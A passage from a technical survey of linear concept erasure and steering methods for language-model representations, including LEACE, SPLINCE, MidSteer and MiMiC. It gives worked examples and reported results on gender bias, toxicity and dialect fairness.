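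LEACE equalises the means only of the classes in its fitting data. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE to erase language identity using twelve languages, among them English, Russian and Japanese, and then trained a linear classifier to identify the language of a sentence. The classifier's accuracy fell clearly for those twelve languages but stayed at almost 100 per cent for six others, including German, Turkish and Swahili. The directions separating the twelve means evidently did not cover even German, which is closely related to English.

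LEACE has since become a standard tool. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain a model's predictions in terms of concepts, uses LEACE as the state-of-the-art erasure method. It applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, because it takes LEACE to require that a label of 0 mean the concept is absent. The derivation above does not require this, and swapping the two labels gives the same eraser.

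The restriction makes more sense as a worry about interpretation. *LIBERTy* takes the difference between a model's predictions before and after erasure as the effect of the concept. However, the erased vector doesn't represent the same patient without the symptom, because LEACE also moves the class without the symptom. In the worked example, the classes start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and both end up at (0, 0), where neither started. So even when the labels do mean presence and absence, the comparison is with an average over the two cases.

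The formula also applies when Z is a number, such as a person's age, though the guarantee then covers only linear predictions scored by squared error.

### Using the label of each input

Once fitted, LEACE needs no labels. It has to estimate the concept from the representation itself, and the estimate is imperfect. If the label of every input is available, a smaller change is possible. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE:

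x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺(z − E[Z])

Here Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels. The subtracted term is the prediction of a linear regression of the representation on the label, minus the overall mean. With class labels, subtracting it shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean, without changing the class's shape. In the example, every member of the first class moves by (−1, 0) and every member of the second by (1, 0), so the mean squared distance moved is 1, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

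Oracle LEACE needs the label, which may be missing when a model is in use, or may be the very thing to be hidden. It also moves two inputs with the same representation but different labels to different places. In the example, a point at (0, 0) moves to (−1, 0) if it belongs to the first class and to (1, 0) if it belongs to the second. The edit therefore adds information about the label to the vectors, in a form that cancels only on average. In tests by He and colleagues, the regression method that made chest tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis used the same calculation. Although Oracle LEACE makes the smallest edit of all, it is probably a poor choice for keeping a label secret.

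### Gender in biographies

The main test of LEACE for reducing bias uses Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga et al., 2019), a dataset of short biographies labelled with each person's profession and binary gender. A classifier that predicts profession may rely on gender, for instance by recognising nurses more reliably when they are women.

Belrose and colleagues passed each biography through BERT without changing its weights and took the last-layer vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of every text. They erased gender from these vectors with LEACE, then trained logistic regressions to recover it. For comparison, they ran INLP and R-LACE with between 1 and 100 deleted directions. LEACE deleted one direction and was the only method to reduce gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster because it uses a direct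 formula instead of gradient-based optimisation.

That result mostly confirms the theorem. Whether erasure makes a profession classifier fairer is a separate matter, which they measured with the true-positive-rate gap. For a profession y,

gap(y) = share of women in y whom the classifier assigns to y − share of men in y whom it assigns to y

If a classifier correctly labels 60 per cent of female surgeons and 80 per cent of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.2. The overall measure is the root mean square of the gaps across professions.

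| | Original vectors | After LEACE | After LEACE, classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on professions | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| True-positive-rate gap | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

In the middle column, the gap fell by more than half while accuracy fell by two points, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. In the last column, about two thirds of the improvement has disappeared. *LEACE* is ambiguous about how the two classifiers were trained. It describes both as fitted to the erased vectors but calls the second a refit, so the first was presumably trained on the original vectors and then applied to the erased ones.

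On that reading, a classifier trained before the erasure relied on the gender direction and lost it, while one trained afterwards could learn to use substitutes. This is the conditional leakage described in the previous section, because the gap compares women and men within a profession, where LEACE does not equalise their means. For an organisation that publishes erased vectors for others to train on, the relevant figure is 0.158, a rather modest reduction from 0.198.

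### Preserving the covariance with a task

The drop in accuracy has its own cause. Gender and profession are associated, so the direction that LEACE deletes also contains information about profession. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect that information with a method called SPLINCE. It removes the concept while keeping the covariance between the representation and a task label exactly as it was. Write a for the cross-covariance with a two-valued concept and c for the cross-covariance with a two-valued task label. The matrix now has two conditions to meet:

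Pa = 0 and Pc = c

The first is the LEACE condition. The second keeps the difference between the means of the two task classes intact. LEACE deletes along a as well, but measures the concept with weights Σ⁻¹a, and these usually respond to the task direction too. The remedy is to correct the weights until they no longer do:

v = Σ⁻¹(a − kc), with k = (cᵀΣ⁻¹a)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

r(x) = x − a(v·x)/(v·a), for centred x

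The value of k makes v·c zero, so the map leaves c unchanged. The map also sends a to zero. An argument like the one for LEACE shows that this is the smallest change that meets both conditions. In whitened coordinates, the conditions determine what happens to every vector in the plane spanned by the concept and task directions, and the change is smallest when the map leaves every vector perpendicular to that plane unchanged. If a and c are parallel, v is zero and the formula fails, because no matrix can delete and preserve the same direction.

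We can add a task to the worked example, with two equally common classes whose means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). LEACE moves these means to (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), which halves the difference between them in the first component. SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which leaves the task means unchanged and still moves both concept means to (0, 0). Its mean squared change is 2, the same as for mean projection and more than the 1.5 for LEACE. It can't be smaller than LEACE's because SPLINCE minimizes the same quantity under an extra condition.

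Suppose a classifier trained on the original vectors predicts the task from the score x₁ + x₂, and we don't retrain it. The positive task class had an average score of 2.

| Map | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change | Average score of the positive task class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 2 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | 2 |

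SPLINCE preserves the average separation that the classifier relied on. In this example, preserving it affects only how confident the predictions are. The scores after the three erasures are x₂, 1.5x₂ and 2x₂. These all have the same sign, so a cut-off at zero gives identical decisions. If the classifier also used a third component, the three maps would give x₂ different weights relative to that component, and some decisions would change.

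Retraining the classifier removes even this difference. Any linear score of an erased vector is also a linear score of the original vector, with weights orthogonal to a. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove only the direction a, so the same set of scores is available after each. A linear classifier trained from scratch, with no penalty on its weights, therefore finds the same best predictions after any of them. In the example, all three leave the classifier with x₂.

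This considerably narrows the cases where choosing SPLINCE over LEACE makes a difference. The choice can change the predictions of a classifier that stays fixed. It can also matter under regularisation, which penalises large weights, because a component that the eraser has shrunk needs larger weights to have the same effect. And it can matter if the edited vector passes through further nonlinear layers, as in the middle of a language model. But if someone erases gender from the biographies and then fits an unpenalised logistic regression, the choice would affect neither the accuracy nor the gap.

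*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* proposes a measure of how much erasing one concept damages another. A concept's score is the amount by which the best probe improves on the best constant prediction. The interference of one concept with another is the share of the second concept's score that is lost when LEACE erases the first. With squared error as the loss, a linear probe in the worked example explains two thirds of the variance of the task label before erasure and half afterwards, so the interference is a quarter. SPLINCE would give the same figure, since the probe is retrained after erasure. Any map that deletes the concept direction loses that quarter of the score, because it was available only through that direction.

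The framework represents the scores of all the concepts and the interactions between them in one topological summary. The user edits the summary, for instance by setting only an unwanted concept's score to zero, and an optimiser then searches for a transformation of the representations that matches the edited summary. Pont and Garth say that the framework can express a broad class of existing erasure criteria through different scores and constraints. With a linear probe, a target score of zero is linear guardedness, the condition that LEACE and SPLINCE share. Other maps also satisfy this condition, so specifying LEACE requires a further constraint on the size of the change, and specifying SPLINCE requires both that constraint and one on the task covariance.

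Pont and Garth's more practical proposal is to transform the representation so that the unwanted concept and the task overlap less, and then apply an existing eraser. Across their datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with about the same leakage of the concept.

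## Steering by shifting the mean

Steering, unlike erasure, moves one class to where the other already is. The usual tool is a steering vector, which Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, define as the difference between two class means at one layer:

s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

Here h is a representation, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces h with

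f(h) = h + αs

A positive strength α makes the concept more prominent, and a negative α makes it less prominent. Some researchers first rescale s to length 1, so that α is the distance moved. The method worked in practice before anyone explained why. An affine map could also rotate or stretch the representations, so it was not obvious that adding a vector would be enough.

### The smallest change that matches two means

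In 2024, Singh and colleagues gave a justification for steering by shifting the mean. They call the class to be changed the source and the other class the target. They apply an affine map Ax + b to source inputs and leave target inputs unchanged. The map must make the two class means equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness, while keeping the mean squared change as small as possible.

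Let μ_s and μ_t be the source and target means. The condition is Aμ_s + b = μ_t, which fixes b once we have chosen A. Substituting for b gives the change to a source input x:

f(x) − x = (A − I)(x − μ_s) + (μ_t − μ_s)

The first term averages to zero over the source class and the second is constant, so the cross term disappears when we square and average:

E‖f(X) − X‖² = E‖(A − I)(X − μ_s)‖² + ‖μ_t − μ_s‖²

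The second term is the squared distance between the means, which no choice of A affects. The first term is a variance, so it can't be negative, and setting A to the identity matrix makes it zero. Then b = μ_t − μ_s, the full-length steering vector from source to target. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of either class.

If the source class varies in every direction, the identity is the only solution for A. Otherwise, A can do anything to the directions in which the source class doesn't vary, because this doesn't change the output for any source input. This is common, since a sample of 500 texts cannot vary in all 768 dimensions of a BERT representation. The identity is still the sensible choice, because new inputs may vary in directions that the sample did not.

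In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). To steer the first class to the second, we add (−2, 0) to its members. Half the inputs move a distance of 2, so the mean squared change over all inputs is 2. With oracle LEACE it was only 1, because each class moves a distance of 1.

The theorem supports a strength of exactly 1. At a strength of 3, the source mean would overshoot the target mean by twice the original gap. The theorem also concerns only distances between vectors, so it doesn't predict how much a given shift changes what the model writes. People who use larger strengths have to find them by experiment.

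### When the class of an input is unknown

The optimal edit requires a label for every input. In a one-dimensional example where the source mean is 2 and the target mean is −2, the steering shift is −4.

| Edit | Source inputs | Target inputs | Gap between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 1, 3, 5 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 4 |
| Shift source inputs only | −5, −3, −1, 1 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 0 |
| Shift every input | −5, −3, −1, 1 | −9, −7, −5, −3 | 4 |
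| Shift every input above 0 | −1, −3, −1, 1 | −5, −3, −1, −3 | 2 |

Shifting every input by the same amount leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. A new probe with its cut-off moved by 4 does as well as before, so the edit gives no protection against probing. The shift may still change the model's behaviour, because later layers keep their old cut-offs and now receive values typical of the target class. The shift also moves target inputs, to values such as −9 that no input had before.

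The last row uses a classifier. Zero is halfway between the means, so the rule shifts any input that is closer to the source mean. It misses one source input in four and wrongly selects one target input in four. Each class mean moves by the shift times the share of the class selected, so the share of the gap that remains is

share of source inputs missed + share of target inputs wrongly selected

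which here is ¼ + ¼ = ½. To steer biographies by gender, Singh and colleagues chose the inputs with a small neural network that was right 96.8 per cent of the time on development data. If it made errors at the same rate for both genders, about 6.4 per cent of the gap between the means would remain.

Using a classifier to decide which inputs to shift makes the edit piecewise affine instead of affine. In the example, the edit leaves inputs up to 0 unchanged and subtracts 4 from inputs above 0. It is discontinuous at 0, since −0.1 stays at −0.1 but 0.1 moves to −3.9. It also maps different inputs to the same output, since 1 and −3 both end up at −3. The optimality proof covers the shift but not its combination with the classifier.

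For toxicity, Singh and colleagues used the nearest-mean rule, which they found worked better during generation than trained classifiers. They also tried shifting every representation. GPT-2 Large generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and an automatic classifier rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest rating for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Singh and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 XL to measure perplexity on the continuations, and the edited GPT-2 Large to measure it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

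| Representations shifted | Highest toxicity, averaged over prompts | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Those nearer the toxic mean | 0.33 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| All | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.65 |

Shifting every representation, rather than only those the nearest-mean rule classed as toxic, nearly doubled the reduction in toxicity but made the text somewhat less fluent. It may have caught toxic representations that the rule missed, or moving non-toxic representations further from the toxic ones may also have helped. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Shifting only the selected representations was meant to limit damage on harmless text, and it kept that damage very small.

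### Choosing a reference point

Instead of adding a steering vector, many researchers delete the component of the representation that lies along it. If s has length 1, the edit is

f(h) = h − (s·h)s

This sets the component along s to zero. But zero has no special meaning in a network. If we added 5 to the first component of every representation and had the next layer subtract it, the model would compute exactly what it did before.

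Deletion would give a very different result, though. In the two-dimensional example, the class means would now be (6, 0) and (4, 0), and deleting the first component would move every point to at least four units from its class's original mean. The mean squared change would be 27 instead of 2. Training a new probe would not reveal the problem, because the class means would still be equal, but later layers would receive values far from those they normally process.

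The remedy is to choose a reference point r and measure the component from there:

f(h) = h − (s·(h − r))s = (h − (s·h)s) + (s·r)s

The last term is a constant, which makes the edit affine instead of linear. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues for such a constant in general. LEACE uses the overall mean as its reference point. Using the target mean instead turns deletion into a form of steering. If s points along the difference of means, the edit moves the source mean to the target mean and leaves the target mean unchanged. This works without labels, but it removes all variation along s within each class.

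Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain deletion is the same as LEACE when the representations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between components. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. The two-class formula for LEACE in the previous section gives a milder condition. The covariance matrix must send the difference of means δ to a multiple of itself, and the overall mean must have no component along δ. The example doesn't meet this condition, because its covariance matrix sends δ = (2, 0) to (4, 2). Deletion along δ still makes the class means equal, but it changes the data more than necessary.

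### Reversing a concept

Subtracting the component twice reflects the representation instead of flattening it:

f(h) = h − 2(s·h)s

An input that was two units on the plural side of zero is now two units on the singular side. To find the best affine version of this operation, Gaintseva and colleagues change one condition in the LEACE problem. LEACE requires the cross-covariance with the label to be zero. Their method, LEACE-Switch, requires it to keep its size and change its sign:

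Cov(f(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z)

The derivation of LEACE needs only a small change. In whitened coordinates, the components that covary with the label must now change sign instead of becoming zero, and the cheapest choice is again to leave the other components alone. The map therefore subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts:

f(x) = x − 2W⁺QW(x − E[X])

In the two-dimensional example, LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0). Subtracting this twice sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂ − x₁, x₂), so the matrix is

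[[−1, 1], [0, 1]]

LEACE-Switch swaps the means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and applying it a second time restores every point. Its mean squared change is 6, compared with 8 for the plain reflection, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂). The plain reflection also changes the covariance between the two components from 1 to −1, while LEACE-Switch leaves it at 1. In general, LEACE-Switch preserves the overall mean and covariance because it is a reflection in whitened coordinates.

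A reflection needs no labels when it is applied, because the same map sends each class to the other. But a reflection that makes a model write about motorcycles when asked about horses also does the reverse, which is a weakness if the user wants only the first change. The condition further assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes, while most texts are about neither horses nor motorcycles.

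### Switching in one direction

MidSteer, short for minimal disturbance steering, uses a separate label for each concept. Let Z₁ be 1 for texts about the source concept and Z₂ be 1 for texts about the target concept. The condition is

Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

After the edit, source texts should relate to the representation as target texts did before. Write a for Cov(X, Z₁), c for Cov(X, Z₂) and Σ for the covariance matrix of X. For one pair of concepts and centred x, the smallest change that meets the condition is

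f(x) = x + (c − a)(v·x)/(v·a), with v = Σ⁻¹a

This is the LEACE formula when c is zero and LEACE-Switch when c is −a. The theorem also covers several pairs at once, as long as the cross-covariances of the source concepts are linearly independent. With one pair, a only has to be non-zero, which means the source concept must be linearly correlated with the activations at the chosen layer.

Matching cross-covariances differs slightly from matching means because a cross-covariance also depends on the class's share of the data. If target texts are twice as common as source texts in the fitting data, the source mean will end up twice as far from the overall mean as the target mean. Fitting on equal numbers of source and target texts avoids this.

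Suppose source and target texts each make up 10 per cent of the data and, over all the data, the two components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. MidSteer then sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₁ + x₂), whereas a reflection that swaps the two concepts sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₁).

| Texts | Mean before | After the reflection | After MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 10% | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
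| Target, 10% | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| All others, 80% | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) |

MidSteer moves the source to the target and leaves the target in place. This requires deleting the direction that separated them, so the edit cannot be undone. Unlike the reflection, MidSteer also moves the other texts slightly.

The condition constrains only the source texts. The target mean stays fixed here because v·c is zero, but v·c may not be zero for real concepts. If source and target resemble each other, as dogs and cats do, v·c may be positive, and MidSteer then pushes the target mean further from the source. "Minimal disturbance" refers to the average change over all the data and doesn't guarantee a small change for any other particular concept.

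### MidSteer on text and images

Gaintseva and colleagues tested three pairs of concepts on Llama-2-7B-chat and two Qwen2.5 models, editing the output of every self-attention block. They estimated each cross-covariance from 1,000 prompts and the overall covariance from 50,000, though 5,000 would have worked nearly as well. They gave the models 80 kinds of request, such as one for a short story about a horse, and ran each with ten random seeds. Another language model rated how much each answer concerned a given concept on a scale from 0 to 10.

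A strength β multiplies the change that each map makes. For the reflections, β = 1 deletes the concept and β = 2 reverses it, while for MidSteer, β = 1 is the solution in the theorem. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Llama 2's outputs at β = 3. Each cell shows the target rating for prompts about the source, followed by the target rating for prompts about the target. An ideal one-way switch would score high on both.

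| Method | Horse → motorcycle | Dog → cat | Chihuahua → muffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1 / 9.7 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 0.0 / 9.7 |
| Plain reflection | 7.8 / 4.4 | 5.1 / 1.7 | 5.0 / 6.8 |
| LEACE-Switch | 7.5 / 3.4 | 5.3 / 2.3 | 6.2 / 8.8 |
| MidSteer | 9.5 / 9.8 | 9.2 / 9.7 | 7.9 / 9.7 |

MidSteer had the best result in every cell of the results table, and the reflections failed as the algebra predicts. For example, Qwen2.5-14B with the plain reflection applied wrote about an old stallion named Max when asked for a story about a motorcycle.

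The optimality theorem doesn't apply to the strengths that worked on text. At a strength of 1, where the condition holds exactly, MidSteer had practically no effect on Llama 2, and prompts about horses still got a motorcycle rating of only 0.1. The rating rose to 8.6 at a strength of 2. Similarly, when LEACE was used for erasure at its exact strength, it lowered the horse rating only from 8.6 to 8.5, according to the Llama judge used in that test. The edits may have had little effect at these strengths because they change only what the attention blocks add, and the vector that runs through the layers still contains the original word.

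High strengths also harmed related concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues switched chihuahuas to muffins at a strength of 5, the dog rating for prompts about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and the muffin rating for those prompts rose from 0 to 3.1. LEACE-Switch at the same strength kept the dog rating at 9.2. Lowering the strength to 3 avoided most of this damage, and the dog rating under MidSteer was 9.5.

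For the image generator SDXL, the exact strengths were enough. The table shows CLIP scores for the switch from horses to motorcycles. These scores measure how well an image matches a description. The last column gives FID, which measures how much a set of edited images differs from the unedited ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Strength | Horse prompts, motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts, motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts, FID |
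|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Plain reflection | 2 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged. However, its strength had to be set carefully. At a strength of 3, it also turned cows into motorcycles. For prompts about cows, the cow score fell from 72.7 to 51.0 and the motorcycle score rose from 41.5 to 66.7.

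The results for more abstract concepts are weaker. In a switch from toxicity to helpfulness on Llama 2, MidSteer at a strength of 5 lowered the toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. LEACE-Switch reached a toxicity score of 0.346 and the plain reflection 0.380. MidSteer had no advantage on Qwen2.5-14B. It raised toxicity slightly at strengths of 1 to 3 and lowered it from 0.265 to 0.256 at 5, while LEACE-Switch reached 0.244 at the same strength.

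In its main results, *MidSteer* reports that switching violence to peace in SDXL at a strength of 5 reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0. In its appendix, the CLIP score for violence fell from 61.1 to 52.8, slightly less than with the plain reflection. MidSteer was better at adding peace, with a CLIP score of 73.5 compared with 64.3 for the reflection.

MidSteer has a practical advantage over a shift that depends on a classifier, because it is a single affine map that an engineer can merge into the model's weights without slowing the model down. But Gaintseva and colleagues compared it only with the two reflections, so their experiments don't show whether it switches concepts more reliably than the selective shift of Singh and colleagues, which also leaves target inputs unchanged except when its classifier is wrong.

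## Steering by matching the mean and the covariance

Adding a steering vector shifts the source class's mean but leaves its covariance unchanged. If toxic representations vary more than non-toxic ones in some direction, they still do after the shift, and a nonlinear probe can use the difference to tell the classes apart. Singh and colleagues therefore require the steered source class to match the target class's covariance as well as its mean. Of the affine maps that meet both conditions, they choose the one with the smallest mean squared change and call it MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals".

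### One dimension

Suppose the source class has mean 0 and variance 4, and the target class has mean 3 and variance 1. The map f(h) = wh + b gives the source class mean b and variance 4w². So b must be 3, and w must be either ½ or −½. The mean squared change is

E(wh + b − h)² = 4(w − 1)² + 9

which is 10 for w = ½ and 18 for w = −½. The smaller change gives

f(h) = 3 + h/2

This map sends h = 2 to 4, whereas mean matching sends it to 5. The input is one standard deviation above the source mean, and 4 is one standard deviation above the target mean. But 5 is two standard deviations above the target mean, which few target inputs would reach if the target class is Gaussian. Mean matching makes the smaller average change, 9 instead of 10, because it only has to match the mean.

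*Representation Surgery* claims in its appendix that matching the mean and covariance is enough to determine the matrix, without also requiring the smallest change. The example shows that this is wrong, because w = −½ also gives the source class the right mean and variance but reverses the order of the inputs. Only the requirement that the change be as small as possible rules out this map. The formula for MiMiC is still correct.

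### The matrix and its factors

With several components, write Σ_s and Σ_t for the covariance matrices of the two classes. The map Ax + b must satisfy

Aμ_s + b = μ_t and AΣ_sAᵀ = Σ_t

Let S be the symmetric square root of Σ_s, so that S·S = Σ_s. If both covariance matrices have full rank, the solution is

A = S⁻¹(SΣ_tS)^½S⁻¹ and b = μ_t − Aμ_s

The factor on the right, S⁻¹, whitens the source class, so its covariance becomes the identity matrix. The middle factor changes this covariance to SΣ_tS. The factor on the left cancels the S on each side and leaves Σ_t. In the one-dimensional example, the three factors are ½, 2 and ½.

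A simpler recipe is to whiten the source class and then multiply by the square root of Σ_t. This produces the right covariance, but in general it also rotates the data, which moves points further than necessary. Suppose both classes have mean zero and uncorrelated components, with variances 4 and 1 in the source class and 1 and 4 in the target class. A quarter turn, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), matches the target covariance with a mean squared change of 10. MiMiC sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁/2, 2x₂), with a mean squared change of 2.

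To see why MiMiC makes the smallest change, take both means to be zero and expand the square:

E‖AX − X‖² = tr(Σ_s) + tr(Σ_t) − 2 tr(AΣ_s)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The conditions fix the first two terms, so the best A maximizes tr(AΣ_s), which is the sum of the covariances between each component and its new value. Among all matrices that meet the covariance condition, the one with the largest trace only stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes, without turning or flipping it. MiMiC's matrix has this form.

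If the two classes have the same covariance, the middle factor equals Σ_s and A is the identity, so MiMiC becomes mean matching. This happens in the two-dimensional example from the previous sections, where the classes differ only in their means.

Matching covariances as well as means gives a stronger guarantee against probes. When two classes have the same mean and covariance, the squares and products of their components also have the same averages. We can treat these squares and products as extra components and apply the theorem on linear guardedness to the longer vector, so no quadratic probe can achieve a lower expected convex loss than the best constant prediction. Matching only the means doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example where the label was the sign of x₁x₂, a quadratic probe could predict the label perfectly.

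### Optimal transport

MiMiC's formula was already known from optimal transport, which *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation through Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) describes as the field concerned with moving mass with the least effort. For example, two equal piles of earth at positions 0 and 2 might have to fill two holes at 3 and 5, with the effort of each move measured as the squared distance. Moving 0 to 3 and 2 to 5 takes 9 + 9 = 18, while moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 3 takes 25 + 1 = 26.

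In Monge's formulation, a map sends each pile to one hole. No such map exists if one pile must fill two holes. Kantorovich's formulation replaces the map with a plan, which may split a pile among several holes. For steering, the piles are the source representations and the holes are the target representations. The earth mover's distance is the lowest possible average cost.

On a line, the optimal map preserves rank, so it sends the median to the median and the top tenth to the top tenth. In a Gaussian distribution, a point's rank depends only on how many standard deviations it is above or below the mean. If both classes in the one-dimensional example are Gaussian, the optimal map between them therefore keeps that number the same, which gives 3 + h/2.

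The same reasoning extends to several dimensions. Whatever plan we choose, its average cost is

‖μ_t − μ_s‖² + tr(Σ_s) + tr(Σ_t) − 2 tr(C)

where C is the cross-covariance between starting points and end points. MiMiC makes tr(C) as large as any plan can, including plans that are not affine. And because an affine map of a Gaussian is Gaussian, and a Gaussian's mean and covariance determine it completely, MiMiC turns the source distribution into exactly the target distribution. No other method could do so at a lower cost. Singh and colleagues credit this result to Knott and Smith, who published it in 1984.

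If the data are not Gaussian, MiMiC is still the smallest affine change that matches the mean and covariance, but the steered source class no longer has the target distribution. Suppose source inputs are −2 or 2 with equal probability, and target inputs are 2.5 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. The means and variances are the same as before, so the map is again 3 + h/2, which sends the source inputs to 2 and 4. No target input has either value, and a classifier that memorises the four values can separate the classes perfectly.

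### Bias by neighbours

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg pointed out that representations can still cluster by gender after linear erasure, which is called bias by neighbours. For example, if the vectors nearest to that of a nurse's biography mostly represent women's biographies, a reader can guess the nurse's gender from them.

Singh and colleagues define an average version of it. Let X and X′ be independent random members of the source class, and let Y be a random member of the target class. The expected bias by neighbours is the absolute difference between E‖X − X′‖² and E‖X − Y‖². Expanding the squares gives

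E‖X − X′‖² = 2 tr(Σ_s)

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + tr(Σ_s) + tr(Σ_t)

After MiMiC, the means are equal and both classes have covariance Σ_t, so both expressions equal 2 tr(Σ_t) and the bias is zero. This doesn't require Gaussian data. Matching only the means removes only the term with the means. In the one-dimensional example, the mean squared distance is then 8 between two source inputs, 2 between two target inputs, and 5 between a source and a target input, so target inputs are still closer to one another than to source inputs.

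An average of zero is quite a weak guarantee, though. The definition uses only the traces of the covariances, so the average can be zero even if the covariances differ. With variances of 4 and 1 in one class and 1 and 4 in the other, mean matching already gives an expected bias of zero, although the classes extend in different directions. A zero average also doesn't rule out local clusters. In the example where MiMiC sends the source inputs to 2 and 4, the mean squared distance is 2 both within the source class and between the classes, but the nearest neighbours of an input at 2 are all other source inputs at 2.

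### Gender in biographies

Real representations may not have such clusters. Singh and colleagues tested MiMiC on the Bias in Bios dataset, using representations from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They steered the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's, then trained a logistic regression to predict which of 28 professions each person had. In preliminary tests, it made little difference which gender they steered. The table gives the overall true-positive-rate gap, followed by accuracy on professions.

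| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.133 / 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

LEACE and mean matching gave almost the same results, as one might expect, since both equalise only the means and the classifier was trained afterwards. MiMiC reduced the gap by 40 per cent for BERT, 58 per cent for GPT-2 and 41 per cent for Llama 2, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Singh and colleagues also tried a method by Xian and colleagues that adjusts the classifier's outputs using a relaxed form of the earth mover's distance. This method lowered accuracy by about five points on BERT and GPT-2, reduced the gap less than MiMiC did, and failed to converge on Llama 2.

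Matching covariances helps even when the classifier is linear, probably because the gap is computed from its decisions, which depend on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Suppose two groups have Gaussian scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 2 and 1. A cut-off one unit above the mean selects 31 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. MiMiC gives every linear score the same mean and spread for both genders. Like LEACE, however, it works over all biographies together rather than within each profession, so some of the gap can remain.

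To measure clustering, Singh and colleagues took 1,000 biographies and found the nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity. After MiMiC, about 52 per cent of the 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender as the biography. They treat 52 per cent as chance because it is the share of men in the dataset. Random neighbours would match about 50 per cent of the time, averaged over both genders, so the result is close to chance by either measure. Mean matching left more clustering. The theorem concerns average squared distances over the whole dataset and doesn't guarantee low clustering among near neighbours, so the test is evidence that these representations have few local clusters by gender after MiMiC.

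### Dialect and sentiment

The association between gender and profession in the biographies is fixed, so Singh and colleagues used tweets to vary the association between dialect and sentiment. The tweets were in African-American English or Standard American English, and emojis were used to label them as positive or negative. Each version of the dataset was balanced by dialect and by sentiment, but the share of positive tweets that were in African-American English ranged from 50 to 95 per cent across versions. They represented each tweet by Llama 2 7B's last hidden state, steered the Standard American English representations towards the African-American English ones, and trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment. The table shows the gap, then the accuracy.

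| Share of African-American English among positive tweets | No edit | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 / 84.5% | 0.047 / 84.5% | 0.048 / 83.8% |
| 70% | 0.113 / 86.3% | 0.024 / 79.9% | 0.030 / 79.8% |
| 90% | 0.165 / 89.8% | 0.043 / 69.5% | 0.038 / 68.7% |
| 95% | 0.193 / 90.7% | 0.069 / 64.7% | 0.086 / 64.7% |

Without steering, the gap tripled as the association grew. With either kind of steering, it stayed near 0.05 or below up to a share of 90 per cent. It rose again at 95 per cent, so Singh and colleagues' conclusion that steering completely removes the dependence on the dataset's bias is slightly too strong. MiMiC had no advantage over mean matching here.

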